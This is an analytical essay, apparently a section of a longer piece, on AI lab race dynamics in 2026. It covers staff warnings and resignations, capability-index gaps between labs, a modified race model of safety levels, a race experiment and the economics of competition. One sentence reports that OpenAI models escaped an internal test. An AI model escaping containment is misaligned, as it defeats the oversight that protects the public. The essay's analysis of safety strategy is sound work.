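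Six people told the *New York Times* that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed (Isaac and Conger, *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*). One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These reactions are the best evidence of Coxon's influence because they were direct responses to his statement.

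Coxon's effect on company policy is much harder to establish. In the same week, Altman told staff that OpenAI would be willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Amodei later said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the essay doesn't mention Coxon and gives two other reasons for his change of view, the speed of recent progress and the Hugging Face attack. Coxon may have affected when the executives spoke and how many people listened, while the summer's events had already given them their reasons.

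By the table's estimate, Coxon's departure set Anthropic back by a few hours. Any larger effect he had came from what he told people, and his post had more than 115 million views. That kind of influence doesn't depend on a lab being short of staff, but it probably weakens with repetition, since a tenth such resignation would be less surprising. Researchers at nonprofits that had long warned of catastrophe helped by quickly spreading his statements. Critics who want faster development took this as a sign of a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the biggest companies, but Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and asked for advice afterwards.

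Coxon has since taken his case to lawmakers, testifying to New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The council was considering a bill to give whistleblowers part of any penalty recovered from an AI company, and another to require independent checks on some systems before deployment in the city. Such rules would still apply if a company's goodwill ran out, a protection that the staff who won Google's pledge could not guarantee.

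Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, where his skills may help with outside scrutiny of the labs. A move like this takes a researcher from one lab without adding one to a rival.

### What employees told Axios in November

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, described arguments inside both companies, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with them. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

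OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and pointed to a pretraining delay that had allowed more time for security.

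Anthropic's answer is a fair reply to people who want models kept internal, because a lab could still use an unreleased model to build a more capable successor, and outsiders would know less about it. It is less adequate for people who want to stop training, because a delay of some weeks is far from what they are asking for. Anonymous accounts from two dozen sources can establish that a dispute exists, but not how many employees hold each view, whether a majority would back a halt, or whether anyone would resign over it.

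Six days later Amodei announced the pretraining delay and the pause in general releases. The report can't have caused the delay, which was already in the October prospectus. The employees' arguments could have caused it if they reached the leadership before the prospectus, but nobody has published an account of how the leadership decided. The pause in releases was closer to what some staff wanted, and may have been a response to them or to the test results that had alarmed them.

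## Whether insiders matter most when labs are roughly tied

By late 2026, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted more caution, and the two companies were each other's closest rivals. Some people considering joining a frontier lab believe one more conscientious researcher is especially valuable in a close race, because a small influence could decide the result. Others conclude that a lab with a close rival has no time for precautions, no matter who asks for them.

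These two views are about different kinds of influence. An insider can affect how much effort a lab puts into safety only if the lab has slack, and can affect which lab wins only if the race is close. A close race usually leaves little slack, so conditions that increase one kind of influence tend to reduce the other.

### The case for joining a close race

Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally productive researchers. A year of work by one of them brings the lab's finishing date forward by about 0.37 days. Finishing dates are uncertain, so suppose also that the actual gap between the lab and its rival is normally distributed around the expected gap, with a standard deviation of three months. The table shows how much the researcher raises the lab's chance of finishing first.

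| Expected gap between the labs | Gain in the chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 points |
| Three months | 0.10 points |
| Six months | 0.02 points |
| Nine months | 0.002 points |

The researcher is about 90 times as likely to decide the winner in a level race as in one with a nine-month gap. Whether that matters depends on how much better one winner would be than the other. RogerDearnaley's illustrative odds that things go right are 80% if the favoured lab wins and 60% if the rival does. With those odds, the researcher's help in a level race raises the chance that things go right by 0.03 percentage points. If an extra year before superintelligence would raise that chance by 2 points, finishing 0.37 days sooner lowers it by at most 0.002 points. On these numbers, even someone who put the odds only two points higher if their own lab won would have a reason to help it win, including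 by making its models more capable.

But the rival's staff can reason the same way. If each lab gains one such researcher, neither lab's odds of winning change and both finish sooner, which leaves only the harm from a faster race. The argument also depends on a real difference between the labs. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he left that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). For someone who agrees with him, it matters very little which of the two wins.

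### How close the labs are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then to June 2026, 17 models led the index, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

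These figures count models, so a lab's new model can take first place from its older one. When o1 took first place, it replaced OpenAI's o1-mini, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days in a row. Judging by the scores and release dates that Epoch AI publishes, OpenAI also led from 11 December 2025 until at least the middle of June 2026. Anthropic came closest on 5 February, when the two labs released models within 0.3 points of each other. The order of the labs therefore changes less often than the seven-week median suggests, although the margins can be tiny.

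The next table gives several developers' best scores as of June 2026. The last column converts the gap into time, assuming the top score rises 15 points a year, roughly its pace since April 2024.

| Developer | Best model with a score | Score | Time behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | One week |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
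| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 10 months |

So two labs were level and the rest were some months behind. The scores are less precise than they look, because the confidence interval around each of the top two is more than 11 points wide. The conversion into months is also rough. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. Since January the open models had been 8 points behind on average, which Edwards and Emberson estimated to be a four-month lag. At 15 points a year, 8 points would be more than six months, so the lags in the table may be about 60% too long. Their October 2025 estimate was three months.

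These scores fit Amodei's statement that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and roughly fit his figure of six to twelve months for the US lead over China. The Chinese companies are close despite having far fewer advanced chips. Anthropic argues in a policy paper on competition with China that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. According to The Decoder, the paper cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic attributes the small gap in model quality partly to chip smuggling and Chinese labs' use of US chips in foreign data centres.

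Alberto doesn't think the field is crowded. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay from September 2026, he argues that two American companies dominate the frontier, that the others will struggle to catch them, and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. The June scores support his claim that two companies dominate. If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic have a lead of months over everyone else but almost none over each other, so they could use that lead to slow down only if they did so together. Amodei argues for such coordination in his September essay, writing that it would give developers time without loss of commercial advantage.

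### What hidden models do to these estimates

The index ranks models that outsiders can test, but labs have better ones they haven't released. In July, OpenAI disclosed that the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and "a more capable unreleased research system" had escaped from an internal test (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI lists an early version of Anthropic's Mythos without a score. OpenAI led the public ranking the whole time Anthropic held Mythos back. If Amodei is right that Anthropic was then several months ahead, the ranking had the two labs in the wrong order.

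Different release habits are enough to cause this. Suppose one lab releases each model a month after finishing it, and its rival waits four months. If the first lab releases its model a month before the rival does, it finished that model two months after the rival finished its own. The gap between public releases can differ from the real gap by as much as the difference between the two delays, which can easily be larger than the public gap itself.

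An insider may know about their own lab's unreleased models but rarely knows about a rival's. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* thought this would make it hard for any lab to yield to another, since it could never be sure that the other was far ahead. The commenter suggested that labs find ways to prove a lead without revealing how they got it, and make enforceable promises to yield to a rival that proves one. No lab has made such a promise, so an insider who takes a job based on how close the race is is guessing. A role that would be useful whether or not the race is close is the safer choice.

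### Cheaper safety at a tie and with a lead

An extension of Armstrong and colleagues' lead formula shows how slack affects the value of safety work. It adds a factor k for how much precautions slow a team, so the leader's safety level becomes lead/(k × enmity), up to a limit of 1. The extension and the numbers derived from it are not from their paper. The table shows what happens when enmity is 0.5 and precautions slow both teams half as much as before.

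| Lead | Safety level, k = 1 | Safety level, k = 0.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At an exact tie, precautions that slow the leader less still change nothing. The gain in safety is largest at a lead of 0.25, the shortest lead at which the improved method allows full safety. At a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could already take every precaution. A smaller improvement helps most at a longer lead. If precautions slow the leader only 10% less, the gain is about 0.02 at a lead of 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 0.1 at a lead of 0.45.

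Extra capability works differently. Suppose a researcher adds 0.01 to one team's capability. If the teams were tied, that team now wins for certain, but with a safety level of only 0.02. If one team led by 0.1, the addition doesn't change the winner. It raises the safety level by 0.02 if the researcher works for the leader and lowers it by 0.02 if they work for the follower.

When teams are tied in this model, a capabilities researcher has complete control over which one wins, and a safety researcher has no influence. But whichever team wins takes almost no precautions, so choosing the winner does little good unless the teams differ in a way the formula leaves out.

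These results depend on several assumptions, including who adopts the cheaper method. One example case has a lead of 0.1 and a method that cuts the cost of precautions by 20%.

| Who uses the cheaper method | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.20 |
| Both teams | 0.25 |
| Only the leader | 0.33 |
| Only the follower | 0.17 |

The last row is lower than the first because a follower whose precautions hold it back less can overtake while giving up less of its own safety, so undercutting is more tempting. A tied team with a private method still gains nothing if the method reduces this burden by 20%. But if its precautions hold it back half as much as its rival's do, it can take all of them and win, because the rival would have to cut its own safety so far that winning was no longer worth it.

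Labs may also hold to a fixed safety standard instead of undercutting each other without limit. Suppose two labs have equal capability, but a careful one works at a safety level of 0.8 and a careless one at 0.5. Let each lab's chance of winning be 50% plus the difference between its score and its rival's. When k is 1, the careful lab wins 20% of the time and the chance of disaster is 44%. When k is 0.5, it wins 35% of the time and the chance of disaster falls to 39.5%. Keeping k at 1 and adding 0.15 to the careful lab's capability would have the same effect. In this example, safety research that lowers k helps even at a tie, because the careful lab can keep its standard without falling as far behind.

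Real labs are more like the second case than the first. OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly tied in 2026, and both slowed some of their work that year. Labs have reasons for caution that don't depend on their lead, such as fear of accidents and of regulators.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* put real people under this kind of pressure in an experimental game. It recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. They played in pairs, with each person in the role of a company developing a technology.

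In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development simultaneously, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe opponent, Unsafe earned 2.4 units and Safe earned 1, while against an Unsafe opponent they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared them.

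Choosing Unsafe put only the player's own earnings at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

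Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People played Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum, whose behaviour differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate amount. The regressions and the discussion indicate that this group played Unsafe more often, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

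The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 338 players' choices from the second round on. The strongest predictor of playing Unsafe was an opponent's Unsafe move in the previous round. In the fullest model, it multiplied the odds by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The link was weaker in the preregistered type of model (coefficient 0.28, p = 0.057). Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

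The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. The effect of being ahead depended on what both players had just done. The table gives the change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each extra step of lead, calculated from the fullest model's coefficients.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 26% lower |
| Only the opponent played Unsafe | 8% lower |
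| Only the player played Unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both played Unsafe | 23% higher |

After a safe round, players who were ahead tended to play more safely, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first moves (p = 0.113), and its sign reversed in a simpler model. After choosing Unsafe, players with a longer lead tended to play Unsafe more. Winners had played Unsafe more often than losers, as one would expect when Unsafe is faster.

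The races were short. The players were members of the public, 44% of them from South Africa, and weren't running companies. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a dangerous AI model could hurt everyone. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The researchers also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so the associations don't establish cause.

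For an insider, the finding about opponents is more useful than the one about position. If labs copy each other's risks, someone who talks their own lab out of a visible gamble may also make the rival's next gamble less likely. This would matter most between close rivals who watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium depends on the same sort of reciprocity. To explain their data, the researchers built a model in which strategies spread through a population according to their payoffs. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. At 60%, starting with Unsafe and then copying did better.

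### Competition is fiercest between equals

Economists have found a related pattern in ordinary industries. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied 311 firms on the London Stock Exchange in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, with the peak close to the median level of competition in the sample.

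To check that competition was causing the change, they used reforms that altered competition for reasons unrelated to innovation, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market, and still found an inverted U. Griffith and Van Reenen's later review of the field, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, also centres on the inverted U.

Aghion and colleagues explain the effect of competition on innovation by the profit a firm gains from innovating. Suppose two tied firms each earn 5 and a firm that pulls ahead earns 10, so the gain from innovating is 5. Fiercer competition might cut the profits of tied firms to 1 but those of a leader only to 9, which raises the gain to 8. Tied firms therefore innovate more to get ahead of each other. A laggard that earns nothing gains 5 by catching up when competition is mild but only 1 when it is fierce,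 so it tries less hard. Their data also supported their prediction that the average distance between leaders and followers grows as competition increases.

If frontier labs behave like these firms, a lab has the strongest commercial reason to put its next chip and its next hire into capabilities when it is tied with its rivals. An insider asking for safety resources then faces the greatest commercial pressure, and a capabilities researcher joins an effort that the company would have funded heavily anyway. The finding about distance also suggests that fierce competition may not keep labs level for long.

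Patents measure new products, however, not recklessness, and British manufacturers of the 1980s weren't afraid that a competitor's product would cause a catastrophe. In the theory, laggards also have less reason to try, while players in the experiment tended to gamble when they were behind, at least after a safe round. Both results can hold, because the players couldn't leave the race and the prize stayed the same however far back they were, whereas a company can spend less when catching up no longer pays. Meta, which was behind, sped up in the summer of 2026 while OpenAI paused, so at least one lagging lab still thought the prize was worth pursuing.

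### One careless leader or several careless equals

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris gives different advice for two situations in which a careless company could become dangerous. In the first, a company with a clear lead in capabilities is careless. In the second, many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time, and he thinks it very likely that at least some of them will be careless.

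He suggests that when the leader is careless, responsible companies further behind should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader could adopt over reducing the risks from their own models. Many outsiders would then be preparing techniques for the ten worried people inside the leading company. This matches the table above, in which a cheaper method does the most good when the leader has it and a little harm when only the follower does.

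If a careless company is roughly tied with more responsible ones, he thinks its worried staff should concentrate on stopping it from causing a catastrophe. He thinks they should give up on using its AI to produce research for everyone's benefit, because people at the more responsible companies can do that.

How much a team inside one company achieves depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a careless company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a team of insiders cuts this to 15%.

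| Situation | Chance of disaster without the team | With the team | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One careless leader, whose models are the only danger | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Two careless equals, either of which could cause a disaster | 36% | 32% | 4 points |
| Two careless equals, where only the first to finish is dangerous | 20% | 17.5% | 2.5 points |

The second row assumes that the two companies' accidents are independent, and the third assumes that each company is equally likely to finish first. Under these assumptions, a team at one of two tied companies is worth between half and four-fifths as much as a team at a sole leader. But both tied companies need a team, and in the second row, adding one at the other company would cut the risk by about another 4 points. Someone choosing between tied companies would do best to go where the fewest people already do this work, which is consistent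 with Shlegeris's view that one more person adds much less at Anthropic.

Safeguards of this sort need little money, so they depend less on a lab's lead than expensive precautions do. Ten people with a small budget can do much the same work at a tied lab as at a leading one. A long lead most helps insiders who want the company to use it to delay, which a careless leading lab may not be willing to do.

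### Staff at a lab that is behind

People at a lagging lab can do harm by being good at their jobs. In the lead formula, when a follower that is 0.1 behind gains 0.05 in capability, the leader's safety level halves from 0.2 to 0.1. Helping a lagging lab catch up does less harm if the leader is careless and would have wasted its lead than if it would have used its lead to take precautions. Staff at a responsible lagging lab might therefore feel they ought to overtake a careless leader, and one commenter on *Ten people on the inside* found it very hard to imagine a lab giving way to a leader it thought irresponsible.

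Safety work at a laggard is more clearly valuable if any lab can cause a catastrophe, as in Gan's model. A company five months behind will have models as capable as today's best in about five months, and it will then need safeguards to match. Its staff can see what went wrong at the leading labs. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. At a laggard, that work would fall to the people who run its tests and secure its computers, and they would have some months to do it.

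At a company that publishes its model weights, nearly all of an insider's influence comes before release, in choices about what the model learns and whether to publish it at all. The company can't take back downloaded weights or add a filter that users are unable to remove. Open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that appears first in a closed model might be available to anyone within the same year.

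A lagging lab can also set an example. Amodei writes in his November essay that his "Race to the Top" works less powerfully for a company that isn't in the lead but still works to some extent, and Mowshowitz agrees that a company can do it from second place or from a tie. The best-known case, Anthropic's first scaling policy, supports them. Two rivals apparently imitated it, although GPT-4 led the index when it was published and would for another five months. The people who drafted the policy therefore had influence without a lead or a close race to help them.
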